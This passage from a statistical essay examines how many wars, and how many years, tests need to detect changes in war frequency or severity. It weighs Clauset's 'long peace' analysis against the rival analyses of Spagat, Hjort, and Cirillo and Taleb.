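A simple case explains most of the pattern. Suppose the change is so large that every tail event comes after the break. Just before the break, the gap is k multiplied by the share of the record that has passed, and dividing by √k leaves that share multiplied by √k. The result exceeds 1.35 only with at least 30 tail events if the break comes a quarter of the way through the record, 8 if it comes halfway, and 4 if it comes three quarters of the way through. An early change towards a heavier tail can therefore go undetected because there is too little calm history to compare it with. With 3,000 observations and at least 75 tail events, the power was 99 per cent or more at all three positions.

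These results look much better than those in the first table, where detecting a threefold change in θ in either direction takes 13 events on each side, even when the date of the change is known. The cusum test reaches 99 per cent power with 20 tail events in total because it also uses the other 980 observations. When the tail index drops from 3 to 1, almost all of the largest values come from the later period, which a simple count shows.

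A list of wars has no background of ordinary observations, because it contains only events large enough to be wars. We could treat each year as an observation and count the years with a large war, but that count would also rise if wars became more frequent and the exponent stayed the same, so it is a poor test of the exponent alone.

Searching for the date also costs power compared with knowing it, as Fagan and colleagues confirmed with simulated wars.

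### What finance can do with thousands of observations

Economists have worked on this problem more than anyone else, partly because they have the data for it. Quintos and colleagues studied the stock markets of Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia from January 1995 to October 1998, which includes the Asian financial crisis. They had between 931 and 937 daily returns for each country. Taking the top tenth as the tail would give about 93 events in less than four years, nearly 90 times the rate at which wars cross Clauset's threshold. Economists who need more data can also use prices recorded within the day, but there is no equivalent for wars.

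They also had a plausible date, July 1997, when all three countries stopped supporting their fixed exchange rates. Their estimates of the tail index before and after were:

| Market | Before | After | Ratio | Test statistic (above 3.84 is significant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 2.54 | 2.15 | 1.18 | 1.51 |
| Malaysia | 2.51 | 1.84 | 1.36 | 5.12 |
| Indonesia | 2.80 | 2.05 | 1.37 | 5.37 |

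The known-date test found a heavier tail in two of the three markets. By the formula above, reliably detecting a ratio of 1.37 takes about 160 independent tail events on each side, which is about a third of all the returns in the sample. The test could therefore miss a change of this size even with more than 900 observations.

Quintos and colleagues then tried three other tests that don't assume a known date. The recursive test estimates the tail index from the first part of the record, adds one observation at a time, and compares each estimate with the one for the full record. The rolling test does the same with a window of fixed length. The sequential test splits the record at every possible date and compares the two sides.

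They compared the three tests in simulations of 500 observations, in which turbulent days tended to cluster, as they do in real markets. When the tail index halved from 4 to 2 midway, the recursive test found the change 53 per cent of the time, the rolling test 36 per cent, and the sequential test almost never. The top tenth of 500 observations is 50 tail events, or 25 on each side of the change. With that many events, the formula gives a power of 69 per cent if the data are independent and the date of the change is known.

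When the tail became lighter, with the index doubling from 2 to 4, the power of the recursive test fell to 9 per cent, while the rolling test stayed at 36 per cent. The largest early observations remain among the largest in the record even after many new ones arrive, so the recursive estimate hardly changes. This is a problem for the study of war, where the main question is whether the tail became lighter after a very violent period. Quintos and colleagues suggest also running the recursive test backwards from the end of the record, so that a tail that became lighter appears to become heavier.

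Betken, Giraudo and Kulik (2020), in *Change-point tests for the tail parameter*, found the same asymmetry in series with long memory, in which turbulence fades very slowly. In one set of simulations with 1,000 observations and relatively weak dependence, they used the top tenth as the tail and changed the tail index halfway through. Their test detected a fall from 1 to 0.5 in 98 per cent of simulations, but a rise from 1 to 2 in only 22 per cent. The false-alarm rate was 8 per cent. With the date of the change known, an F-test on 50 independent events on each side would detect either change about 93 per cent of the time.

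Long memory also produced false alarms, and more data did not reduce them. In the simulations with the strongest dependence, a tail index of 2.5 and the top fifth of observations as the tail, the test falsely indicated a change 17 per cent of the time with 300 observations and 21 per cent of the time with 1,000. Betken and colleagues applied their method to 2008 data from the S&P 500 index of American shares and found a change one day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

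## Telling a change in frequency from a change in severity

Tests on the tail index θ use the sizes of wars and ignore how often wars begin. If wars became half as common but stayed just as deadly, such a test would detect no change, even though there would be half as many wars on the scale of the Second World War.

The yearly rate of wars with at least x deaths is R(x) = λ × (x/u)^(−θ), where λ is the arrival rate and u is the threshold. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

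ln R(x) = ln λ − θ × ln(x/u)

A fall in the number of very large wars could therefore come from either term, but only a change in θ affects large wars more than small ones.

The Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths are 2,356 times Clauset's threshold of 7,061, and ln 2,356 is 7.76. If θ fell from 0.53 to 0.43, ln R would rise by 0.1 × 7.76 = 0.78, and wars this deadly would become e^0.78, or about 2.2, times as frequent. Their frequency would rise by the same factor if λ became 2.2 times as large and θ stayed the same. The table compares the two changes.

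| | θ falls from 0.53 to 0.43 | λ rises from 0.28 to 0.61 wars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wars above 7,061 deaths | No more frequent | 2.2 times as frequent |
| Wars above 100,000 deaths | 1.3 times as frequent | 2.2 times as frequent |
| Wars above a million deaths | 1.6 times as frequent | 2.2 times as frequent |
| Wars as deadly as the Second World War | 2.2 times as frequent | 2.2 times as frequent |
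| Median war above the threshold | Rises from 26,000 deaths to 35,000 | Stays at 26,000 deaths |
| Wars needed for 80 per cent power | 360 before and 360 after | 20 before and 43 after |
| Years needed on each side | 1,280 | 70 |

The estimates of ln θ and ln λ from n events both have a variance of about 1/n, so both parameters are estimated with about the same relative precision. But a small relative change in θ has a larger effect on the frequency of the largest wars. A 1 per cent rise in λ makes a war the size of the Second World War 1 per cent more frequent, while a 1 per cent fall in θ makes it about 4 per cent more frequent.

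This sensitivity also affects estimates of the present risk. The fitted values of λ and θ imply a war of that size about once every 217 years, whereas Clauset's own simulations give once every 161 years. Lowering θ from 0.53 to 0.49 would remove the difference, and that change is a little over half of θ's standard error.

### How many events reveal a change in the rate

Suppose we know the old rate exactly and want to test whether the rate has since fallen to a fraction f of it. Let μ be the number of events we would expect in the later period at the old rate. If the rate has fallen, we expect fμ events instead.

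The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever the average. As with θ, 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level requires a true difference of 2.80 standard errors, which here is 1.40. So √μ − √(fμ) must equal 1.40, which gives:

μ = 1.96 / (1 − √f)²

For a halving of the rate, f is 0.5 and μ is about 23. For a 30 per cent fall, f is 0.7 and μ is about 74. The approximation slightly underestimates μ because counts are whole numbers. An exact calculation for the halving gives 25.

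The 23 events are those expected at the old rate, so they correspond to a length of time. If the rate halved, only about 12 would happen in that time, and that shortfall is the evidence of a change. If large wars stopped, the test would detect it after 3.7 expected events, or about 13 years, because the chance of seeing none by luck at the old rate is then 2.5 per cent. Those 13 years would add no data to a test on θ, because there would be no new wars to measure.

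The next table converts expected numbers of events into years for three groups of wars. The first is every war on the Project Mars list, which had 1.34 new wars a year between 1800 and 1950. The second is the wars on the Correlates of War list with more than 7,061 deaths, which occurred about once every three and a half years. The third is the Project Mars wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers, which occurred about once every 15 years up to 1950.

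| Fall in the rate | Expected events needed | Years, all Mars wars | Years, wars above 7,061 deaths | Years, Mars wars above 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 744 | 555 | 2,640 | 11,200 |
| 20% | 176 | 131 | 625 | 2,660 |
| 30% | 74 | 55 | 260 | 1,120 |
| 50% | 23 | 17 | 82 | 350 |
| 75% | 8 | 6 | 28 | 120 |

The old rate is itself an estimate, which makes the test harder. If the earlier period had n events, 1/μ has to equal (1 − √f)²/1.96 − 1/n. With the 51 wars on Clauset's list as the baseline, detecting a halving takes 41 expected events instead of 23, and no amount of later data could reliably reveal a fall smaller than 35 per cent. With the 203 Mars wars up to 1950 as the baseline, that limit drops to 19 per cent.

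Counting small wars is the quickest way to detect a change in frequency, but the result applies to the largest wars only if θ has stayed the same. Suppose the rate of wars above 7,061 deaths fell by 40 per cent while θ fell from 0.53 to 0.43. The rate of wars above a given death toll would fall for tolls below about 1.2 million and rise for higher ones. Wars at least as deadly as the Second World War would be 1.3 times as frequent. If the baseline were known, the fall in the count would be detectable after about 140 years, but detecting the change in θ would take more than a thousand years.

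An even smaller change in θ would cancel the benefit. If θ fell from 0.53 to 0.46, the largest wars would be as frequent as before despite the 40 per cent fall in the total number of wars, and detecting that change would take about 780 wars before it and 780 after.

### The decline in conventional war after 1950

Spagat and colleagues applied this kind of test to Project Mars, asking whether wars occurred at the same rate from 1951 to 2011 as from 1800 to 1950. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 82 wars in those 61 years. Project Mars lists 49, and the chance of so few is below 1 in 10,000 if the rate had not changed.

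They then repeated the test for every possible minimum war size. The table shows three of these minimums, using their low estimates of soldiers killed in action. The last column uses the formula above and treats the old rate as known.

| Wars counted | Expected after 1950 | Actual | Smallest fall the test would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 49 | 29% |
| Above the median of 4,178 killed | 40 | 28 | 40% |
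| Above 100,000 killed | 4 | 4 | Over 90% |

For wars above the median size, the chance of 28 or fewer is a little over 3 per cent. The evidence weakens further as the minimum war size rises, and Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown among the largest quarter of wars. For wars above 100,000 killed, the observed number matches the expected number. This is weak evidence of no change, because the result would have been significant only if there had been no such wars at all. If their rate had halved, the test would have detected it 13 per cent of the time.

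Spagat and colleagues calculated the power of their own test in a similar way. For each old rate and slowdown, they worked out how often the count over 61 years would fall in the lowest 2.5 per cent of counts that the old rate would produce. Above-median wars occurred at a rate of 0.59 a year over the whole period, and at that rate the test would miss a 30 per cent slowdown more than half the time. This agrees with the formula, which requires 74 expected wars to detect a 30 per cent fall, about twice the 36 expected in 61 years at that rate. The test would probably detect a slowdown of 40 or 50 per cent, even at somewhat lower rates. It would probably miss one of 10 or 20 per cent even at 1.5 wars a year, the 19th-century rate for wars of all sizes. In *The Decline of Conventional War*, the slides for a talk on the same work, Spagat (2023) concludes that a substantial slowdown among large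 wars would be unlikely to reach statistical significance.

The paper calculates its p-values as if the pre-1950 rate were known exactly, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. A simple alternative is to take the total number of wars as given. If the rate did not change, each war had a 61 in 212 chance of starting after 1950. For all 252 wars, the chance of 49 or fewer in the later period is still below 1 in 1,000. For the 126 wars above the median, the chance of 28 or fewer rises to about 6 per cent, so this result is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

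The evidence for a fall in frequency also depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. The Mars list has about 1.5 new wars a year in the 19th century, 1.04 from 1900 to 1950 and 0.80 after that. Much of the fall had therefore happened by 1950. The evidence for a further fall is much weaker, with a p-value of 0.07 when Spagat and colleagues compare the last two periods.

A Poisson process with a constant rate also passed a test against the data for the whole of 1800 to 2011, with a p-value of 0.39. If the rate fell by 40 per cent, this test failed to detect it. Richardson's year-by-year test had the same weakness.

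The evidence for a decline looks much stronger when Spagat and colleagues divide deaths by world population. The slowdown is then significant for wars that killed more than about 2.7 people per 100,000, which is over 200,000 deaths today. But Clauset's warning about population growth applies. If population tripled while λ stayed the same and θ stayed at 0.53, the number of wars above that per-capita threshold would fall by 44 per cent. The risk to a randomly chosen person would have fallen, but wars would be as frequent and as deadly as before.

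These figures come from a working paper by Spagat and colleagues, dated March 2023, which Royal Holloway, University of London, lists as unpublished. The paper's separate Bayesian analysis finds a probable decline overall but is ambiguous for the largest wars.

### One likelihood for both

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under given parameter values. For n wars above the threshold in T years, where y is the logarithm of each war's size divided by the threshold, the joint log-likelihood of λ and θ is:

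ln L = [n ln λ − λT] + [n ln θ − (1 + θ) × Σy] + constant

The first bracket contains only λ, the number of wars and the length of the record, while the second contains θ and the sizes. Maximising the first gives λ = n/T, and maximising the second gives the earlier estimate, θ = n/Σy. If the threshold is fixed and sizes don't depend on timing, an error in one estimate does not affect the other.

To test for a change at a known date, we fit the two periods separately (subscripts 1 and 2) and then together (subscript 0). Twice the improvement in ln L from fitting them separately splits into two parts:

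G for frequency = 2 × [n₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) + n₂ ln(λ₂/λ₀)]

G for severity = 2 × [n₁ ln(θ₁/θ₀) + n₂ ln(θ₂/θ₀)]

Each part is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 3.84. To test whether frequency or severity changed, we add the two parts and compare the sum with 5.99.

For the Mars wars before and after 1950, G for frequency is 11.6. The share of wars above the median size, a rough measure of severity, was 48 per cent (98 of 203) up to 1950 and 57 per cent (28 of 49) afterwards. G for this difference is 1.2, well within what chance would produce. The Mars list is therefore strong evidence that conventional wars became less frequent but no evidence that they became smaller, though it can't rule out a change in severity. Even if a power law held for all the wars above the median, comparing the sizes of 98 earlier wars with 28 later ones would reliably detect a change in θ only if it were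 by a factor of about 1.8 or more.

The separation does not depend on the power law, because another size distribution would change only the second bracket. This is useful because the power law is disputed. According to *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel argued in a 2024 working paper that a log-normal distribution makes more sense for war deaths.

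Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, also isolated severity by measuring the share of wars above a given size. In his list of 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars, about three began each year, with no clear trend. For each possible break year between 1859 and 1970, he estimated the probability that the share of large wars had fallen. Averaged over the size thresholds, this probability never rose above 0.37 for raw death counts. When he divided deaths by world population, it was at least 0.66 for a break in 1947.

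The raw figure probably understates any decline. Van Weezel compared the earlier period with both periods combined, which dilutes any difference between the two periods. His average also includes the smallest size on the list, 1,000 deaths. Every war meets that threshold, so the probability of a decline there is zero by construction.

Measured changes in frequency also depend on the denominator. Some researchers divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight each other. Clauset points out that the number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of states, so if the number of states doubled and the number of wars stayed the same, the rate per pair would fall by about three quarters. *Is War Less Deadly?* also adjusts for countries' opportunities to fight, but finds that the frequency of war has been mostly stable over 200 years. Its data cover confrontations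 between states, so they omit many of the 19th-century wars that produce the decline on the Mars list.

Clauset's test of the period since 1945 covers only changes in severity. He kept the actual starting years of the 95 wars on his list and drew a new size for each at random from the recorded sizes. He then compared the number of large wars in these simulated histories with the real number. A fall in the number of wars can't count against his stationary model, because every simulated history would contain the same fall.

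## How long the peace since 1945 must last to count as evidence

Since 1945, states have fought few large wars against one another, and none on the scale of the World Wars. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this the long peace. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before a statistical test could distinguish it from chance. That figure depends heavily on the starting date and on which wars are counted.

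### The simulated histories

Clauset lists 95 wars and classes the top quarter, the 24 with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen of the large wars began between 1823 and 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, an average of one every 12.8 years. Ten of the 19 began between 1914 and 1939.

Clauset simulated histories that keep the real dates of the wars and redraw only their sizes, so any quiet stretch in them is due to chance. Of these histories, 62 per cent contain a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, which makes the long peace look ordinary. About 11 per cent contain a 27-year stretch with ten or more large wars, like the one that began in 1914.

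The 62 per cent is the chance that a stretch this quiet turns up at some point in 181 years, and the chance that it falls in 1940 to 2003 in particular is much lower.

| What would have to happen by luck | Chance |
|---|---|
| Some 64-year stretch between 1823 and 2003 has five or fewer large wars | 62% |
| The years 1940 to 2003 have five or fewer, if large wars arrive at their average rate | 15% |
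| The years 1940 to 2003 have five or fewer, if the 39 wars that began then have randomly drawn sizes | 5% |

The last row applies Clauset's simulation to those years. About a quarter of the 39 wars, or ten, should have been large, but only five were. The middle row gives a higher chance because it does not account for the number of wars that began, which was above average after 1940.

The two lower figures exaggerate the evidence for a change, because people chose the starting date after seeing what came before it. The Second World War and the Russo-Finnish war both began in 1939, and a period that starts just after a cluster of disasters will tend to look quiet. If the later period starts in 1914 instead, 15 of its 57 wars were large (26 per cent), compared with 9 of the 38 earlier ones (24 per cent). The 62 per cent figure, however, understates the evidence. Nuclear weapons and the United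 Nations both date from 1945, so there were reasons to expect a change then rather than at an arbitrary point in the 19th century. Some studies, such as Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) on the same list of wars, try to deal with this problem by searching for the date of a break.

Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, fitted power laws to the wars before and after the end of 1945 and got almost the same exponent α (1.54 and 1.55). With so few wars in the later period, that agreement is weak evidence that the tail stayed the same.

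### Where the 100 to 140 years come from

Clauset extended each simulated history past 2003, adding a new war every 1.91 years on average, as in the past. He extended the real record by assuming that large wars would continue at one every 12.8 years. The long peace becomes statistically significant when 95 per cent of the simulated histories have accumulated more large wars than the extended record. In his simplest model, this takes about 100 years.

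A plain Poisson count would make the long peace statistically significant around 2060, some 40 years before Clauset's earliest date. The whole record has 24 large wars in 181 years, or one every 7.5 years on average. At that rate, we would expect about 16 large wars in the 120 years from 1940, but there would be nine if the pattern of the long peace continued. The chance of nine or fewer when we expect 16 is a little under 5 per cent.

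Clauset's method takes longer than a Poisson count that starts in 1940 because his running totals start in 1823 and include the violence of 1914 to 1939. By 2003 the real total and the average simulated total were both 24 large wars, because the simulations draw from the same sizes. The quiet years up to 2003 only cancelled the earlier surplus. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes Clauset as saying that the long peace "has simply balanced the books". After 2003, a shortfall grows by one large war about every 18 years. A Poisson count that starts in 2003 needs the same 120 years as one that starts in 1940, so it ends in the 2120s, inside Clauset's range.

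The fresh count only roughly approximates his simulations. If there were no large wars after 2003, it would reach the 5 per cent level in 23 years, whereas Clauset found that his date would come only a few decades sooner. By 2003 his simulated totals already differ from one another by several wars, and the real total has to fall below nearly all of them.

Clauset reached similar conclusions with two other stationary models, in which the number of large wars varies more from one simulated history to the next. The number varies more if the dates of the wars are random as well as their sizes, or if the sizes come from fitted power laws, whose exponents are uncertain, instead of from the list. More variation means a longer wait, because the real record must fall further behind before it stands out. In the simple count, the wait is proportional to the variance, so 40 per cent more variance would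 turn 100 years into 140. The 100 years come from the simplest model, so the upper end of the range presumably comes from one of the others.

Spagat and van Weezel object to treating any such date as a cutoff, because evidence builds up gradually and the 5 per cent level is a convention. If a hundred more years of peace would count against the idea that nothing has changed, fifty more would also count against it, though less strongly.

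### The record since 2003

Clauset's data stop in 2003. Since then, one war between states, Russia's war on Ukraine, has clearly passed 26,625 battle deaths. Estimates of the dead differ widely, but all are far above that number. The wars in Syria and in Ethiopia's Tigray region were also very deadly, but they were mainly civil wars.

There were six large wars in the 86 years from 1940 to 2025, while the average rate predicts 11.4. At that rate, the chance of six or fewer is 6 per cent, and it would be 3 per cent without the war in Ukraine. By 2003 there had been five, and the chance of five or fewer was 15 per cent. The plain count is now close to statistical significance, but people chose its starting date because of what came before it.

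On Clauset's method, the evidence has barely moved. The real total is 25 large wars, and a stationary process would have produced about 27.

### When a class of war disappears

Many people find the absence of another world war more striking than the number of large wars. If a class of events used to occur once every T years on average, the chance of seeing none for t years at that rate is e^(−t/T). This chance falls to 5 per cent when t is T × ln 20, which is almost exactly 3T. A kind of war that happened once a generation therefore has to be absent for about three generations before its absence is significant at the 5 per cent level.

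Under Clauset's model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens once every 161 years on average. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of seeing none in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 is 61 per cent. The world would have to go about 480 years without such a war, until the 2420s, for its absence to count as evidence of a change.

Waiting for 3T years also makes for a weak test. If the rate of such wars halved in 1945, the chance of getting through the 480 years without one would be only 22 per cent, so the test would usually miss the improvement. The rate would have to have fallen by 93 per cent for the test to have 80 per cent power.

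The 3T rule also assumes that T is known. Clauset's estimate of 161 years uses the sizes of all the wars on his list, which is reasonable if the power law holds. An estimate based only on the number of wars as large as the Second World War would rest on one event in the 123 years from 1823 to 1945. If k events happened in L years and then none for A years, the chance that all of them fell in the earlier period by luck alone is (L/(L + A))^k. With k = 1, this reaches 5 per cent only when A is 19 times L, which here is more than 2,300 years.

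Wars between great powers used to be more common, so their absence says more. By one common reckoning there were nine after 1815:

- the Crimean War (1853)
- the Franco-Austrian War (1859)
- the Austro-Prussian War (1866)
- the Franco-Prussian War (1870)
- the Russo-Japanese War (1904)
- the First World War (1914)
- the Soviet-Japanese fighting at Khalkhin Gol (1939)
- the Second World War (1939)
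- the Korean War (1950), in which American and Chinese troops fought each other

There were nine great-power wars in the 138 years from 1816 to 1953, or about one every 15 years, so the 3T rule requires 46 years without one, and 72 have passed. Allowing for the uncertainty in the old rate, the chance of a gap this long if the rate had not changed is 2.3 per cent. Leaving out the Korean War, on the grounds that China was not yet a great power, hardly changes this figure.

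The assumption that the nine wars were independent is weak. Four of them happened between 1853 and 1871, and the unification of Italy and Germany connects three of those. Another four happened between 1914 and 1953. If we count three bursts of great-power war instead of nine wars, the chance of a gap as long as the present one rises to 28 per cent, and the gap would have to last almost 240 years to be significant. Earlier gaps lasted 38 years, from 1815 to 1853, and 33 years, from 1871 to 1904, and the present one is about twice as long as either.

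### Pinker, Cirillo and Taleb, and Spagat

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the long peace famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence has declined over the long run. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about risk and extreme events, replied that the long peace was a statistical illusion. Pinker answered that his chapter on it described the past, in which wars between great powers and between developed countries had fallen to unprecedented lows, and was not a forecast. He said he had never claimed that major wars were impossible, and that the decline still needed an explanation, which could be luck.

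Pinker's claim is narrower than the one Clauset tested. Clauset counts Korea, Vietnam and the Iran-Iraq war as large wars, but only Korea involved direct fighting between great powers. Counting only wars between great powers comes closer to Pinker's claim and supports it better, at least if the wars were independent.

Taleb then took up the question with the statistician Pasquale Cirillo, using a list of 565 wars that goes back to Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in the first century. To get a finite average from a heavy tail, they applied a logarithmic transformation that removes the ceiling set by world population, fitted the tail, and transformed the result back. In *On the tail risk of violent conflict and its underestimation*, they conclude that the true average is probably at least three times the average of the recorded wars, because a limited record is likely to lack the very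 largest events. If so, a quiet period can look like progress because it is being compared with an average that is too low. They also could not reject a model in which the process that produces wars stays the same over time, and they write in a companion paper that there is "no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk".

Spagat and van Weezel reject that conclusion. Cirillo and Taleb had refused to let other researchers examine their data, so nobody could check the results. They also never tested for a break at a particular date. Fitting one model to two thousand years of wars can easily hide a recent change. Spagat and van Weezel compare this to flipping a coin 565 times, with a 50 per cent chance of heads for the first 500 flips and 30 per cent for the last 65. A test on all 565 flips would detect the bias only about one time in five, while a test on the last 65 alone would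 detect it about nine times in ten.

They also object to treating a list of the dates and sizes of wars as the only evidence, which would exclude peace treaties and international institutions. Spagat grants in the slides for a talk that if the future is like the past, another huge war is only a matter of time. He calls this a truism because the question is whether the world has become more peaceful. If it has, extrapolating from the past exaggerates the danger.

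Their own test used a list of 574 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars, and divided each war's deaths by world population. They calculated the share of wars up to 1945 that reached a given size, then how likely it was that so few of the 212 later wars would reach that size if the share had stayed the same.

| Size, in battle deaths per 100,000 people worldwide | Wars up to 1945 | Wars from 1946 to 2007 | Chance if nothing changed |
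|---|---|---|---|
| 781 (Second World War) | 1 | 0 | 56% |
| 499 (First World War) | 2 | 0 | 31% |
| 52 (American Civil War) | 3 | 0 | 17% |
| 51 (Chinese Civil War, second phase) | 3 | 1 | 47% |

Adding one war slightly smaller than the American Civil War raises the chance from 17 to 47 per cent. With a break in 1945, none of the cut-offs tested gave a significant result, although most suggested a decline. Many became significant when the break was moved to 1950, which puts the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War in the earlier period.

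As Spagat and van Weezel point out, their results do not contradict Clauset's, because he uses raw death counts and they found that dividing deaths by population was essential to theirs.

### Does the record limit how much could have changed?

Clauset argues that the record limits how large any change since 1945 could be, because if the rules had changed dramatically, the wars since then would already look different from what a stationary model produces. Some reports overstate his claim. Yirka (2018), in *A statistical look at the probability of future major wars*, summarised the finding as showing nothing special about the current peace. In his university's summary, Clauset said that "the efforts to create peace have not changed the frequency of war". In the published version he says, more carefully, that those efforts have not yet changed the statistics enough to tell whether they are working.

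Comparing five large wars in the later 64 years with 19 in the earlier 117 years gives a rate ratio of 0.48, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.33. The record is therefore compatible with anything from an 86 per cent fall in the rate after 1940 to a rise of a third. Even if the earlier rate were known exactly, a one-sided Poisson test on the later 64 years would have detected a halving of the rate only 41 per cent of the time.

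The record since 1945 sets no limit on how far the risk of the very largest wars, which matter most, may have fallen. Spagat and van Weezel consider the hypothesis that wars with more than five million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945. The data cannot rule this out, because no war since then has come close to that size. The data are also consistent with no change in risk. Clauset's fitted power law puts such wars at about one every 115 years, which gives a 50 per cent chance of seeing none from 1946 to 2025.

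Clauset also does not think that the rules of war have always been the same. In *Here's Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, an interview in Nautilus, he discusses his estimate that a war with a billion battle deaths would take a median of 1,339 years to arrive if the present rules continued, with a 5 per cent chance of one within 400 years. Human history is much longer than that and contains no such war, so he concludes that the rules must have changed at some point before the last two centuries. But world population only reached a billion in about 1800, so a war of that size was impossible before then under any rules, which weakens his argument.

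Large regional changes could also cancel out and leave the worldwide total stable. Clauset suggests that war may have become rarer among the European powers while it became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, and that the two trends may be connected. If so, peace in Europe could be a large and real change even though the worldwide total appears stable. Testing each region separately would leave even fewer wars to work with. But Clauset told Nautilus that a model with information on where wars were fought, who fought them and why might shorten the wait of 100 to 140 years.

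## Choosing the date of the break

The case against Clauset's stationary model, in which the process that produces wars never changes, depends on finding a date when it did. Researchers have proposed 1945, 1950 and 1965 for roughly the same set of wars, and they found the last two dates by searching the death tolls. An ordinary test assumes the date was chosen without looking at the data, which isn't true of 1950 or 1965.

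### What a search costs

If the date is known, the test on θ detects a change when the difference in ln θ, divided by its standard error and squared, exceeds 3.84. A tester who tries every date and keeps the best one will usually get a larger value, because some stretch of wars always looks milder than the rest by chance.

A list of 51 wars can be split in two at 36 places, even after leaving out the first and last 15 per cent. If θ never changed, the largest test statistic from those 36 splits would still exceed 3.84, the ordinary threshold, about 33 per cent of the time. Someone who searched for the date and then applied the ordinary test would therefore have that false-alarm rate instead of 5 per cent.

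The remedy is to work out how large the biggest of these values would be by chance, as the econometrician Donald Andrews did in 1993. When the search covers the middle 70 per cent of a long record, the biggest value has to exceed about 8.7. This is lower than the 10.2 or so needed for thirty-six independent tests, because neighbouring splits share nearly all their wars. For a list as short as 51 wars, the right cut-off is probably nearer 8. The search leaves out the ends because two or three wars give a very unreliable estimate of θ, and including them would raise the cut-off. The cusum cut-off of 1.35 already allows for a search.

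Trying only a few dates requires fewer extra events. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm equally among the dates, so a test of three dates uses a threshold of 1.7 per cent for each. The table shows how many events a test needs for 80 per cent power with this correction.

| Dates tried | Squared value needed | Events on each side if θ changes by a factor of 1.5 | Events on each side if θ doubles |
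|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 96 | 33 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 116 | 40 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 128 | 44 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 143 | 49 |
| Every date in the middle 70 per cent | 8.7 | 175 | 60 |

The last row slightly overstates how many extra events are required, because a neighbouring date can pass the test when the true one just fails. Even so, not knowing the date nearly doubles the number of events needed. For wars above Clauset's threshold, detecting a change by a factor of 1.5 would take about 620 years on each side of the break instead of 340.

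### A break in 1965

In a University of Oslo blog post, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort reanalysed the wars Clauset had studied. He took the 51 wars with more than 7,061 deaths and let θ have one value before a date and another after it. The best fit was 7 February 1965, the start date of the Vietnam War in the Correlates of War list.

There are 37 wars before that date and 14 after it. The exponent α is 1.45 for the first group and 1.93 for the second, so θ rises from 0.45 to 0.93, a ratio of 2.06. About one war in 33 above the threshold would reach the size of the Second World War before the break, compared with about one in 1,350 after it. Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 and calls it particularly convincing.

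That p-value looks too small even for a date fixed in advance. The exact F-test, with 74 and 28 degrees of freedom, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.018. Swapping the degrees of freedom gives 0.007, which may be how the figure arose.

The larger problem is that the date was chosen by a search. The logarithm of 2.06 is 0.72 and its standard error is √(1/37 + 1/14), or 0.31, so the difference is 2.3 standard errors. The square of this is 5.3, which is above 3.84 but below 8 and well below 8.7. The likelihood-ratio version gives 4.7. If θ had never changed, a search through all the dates would produce a value this large roughly one time in five.

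The best date also depends heavily on the Vietnam War, which has about a million battle deaths on this list and, judging by the group averages, seems to be the last of the 37 earlier wars. Moving it into the later group would lower the ratio to about 1.6 and the squared value to about 2.4, which would not be significant even if the date had been known in advance. A search for the split that makes the later period look mildest will often choose a date straight after an enormous war.

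Hjort also ran two tests that don't require a break date to be chosen in advance. The first, a cusum test on the log sizes, again had its largest gap at the Vietnam War, but Hjort concedes that the gap was too small to reject a constant θ. On his figures it reaches about 0.85, below the cut-off of about 1.35. If θ were constant, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly half the time in a long record. The second test, a version with weights tuned to this kind of change, gave a p-value of 0.06.

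Despite the 0.007, Hjort's collaborator Céline Cunen says in the Peace Research Institute Oslo article *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* that the 1965 date is not clear enough to be "bomb-proof". θ may still have changed, because with 37 wars on one side of the break and 14 on the other, a test that searches for the date would reliably detect only a change of roughly threefold or more.

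### Modelling the smaller wars too

Hjort and Cunen then worked with the political scientist Håvard Mokleiv Nygård on the study of the 95 wars mentioned earlier. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, model all 95 instead of the 51 in the tail, and find that 1950 is the most likely date of a change. Cunen and Hjort (2020) give the formula in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*. With one letter changed to avoid a clash with the exponent α, it is:

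P(size ≤ x) = [w/(1 + w)]^β, where w = ((x − 1,000)/μ)^θ

Here μ sets the scale, β mainly shapes the smaller wars, and θ is the same tail index as before.

This adds 44 wars but changes the question. A break can now come from any of the three parameters, and Cunen and Hjort describe the change as a fall in the median war as well as a lighter tail. Better battlefield medicine alone could lower the median. Letting three parameters change also raises the cut-off. The test statistic has to exceed 7.8 if the break date is known and about 14.1 if the date is found by searching.

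The estimate for 1950 comes with a confidence curve, which shows how well the data support every other date. To draw one, a researcher takes each possible date in turn and:

1. measures how much worse the model fits with the break at that date than at the best date;
2. simulates many records that really do have a break at that date, and measures the same gap in each;
3. plots the share of simulated gaps that are smaller than the real one.

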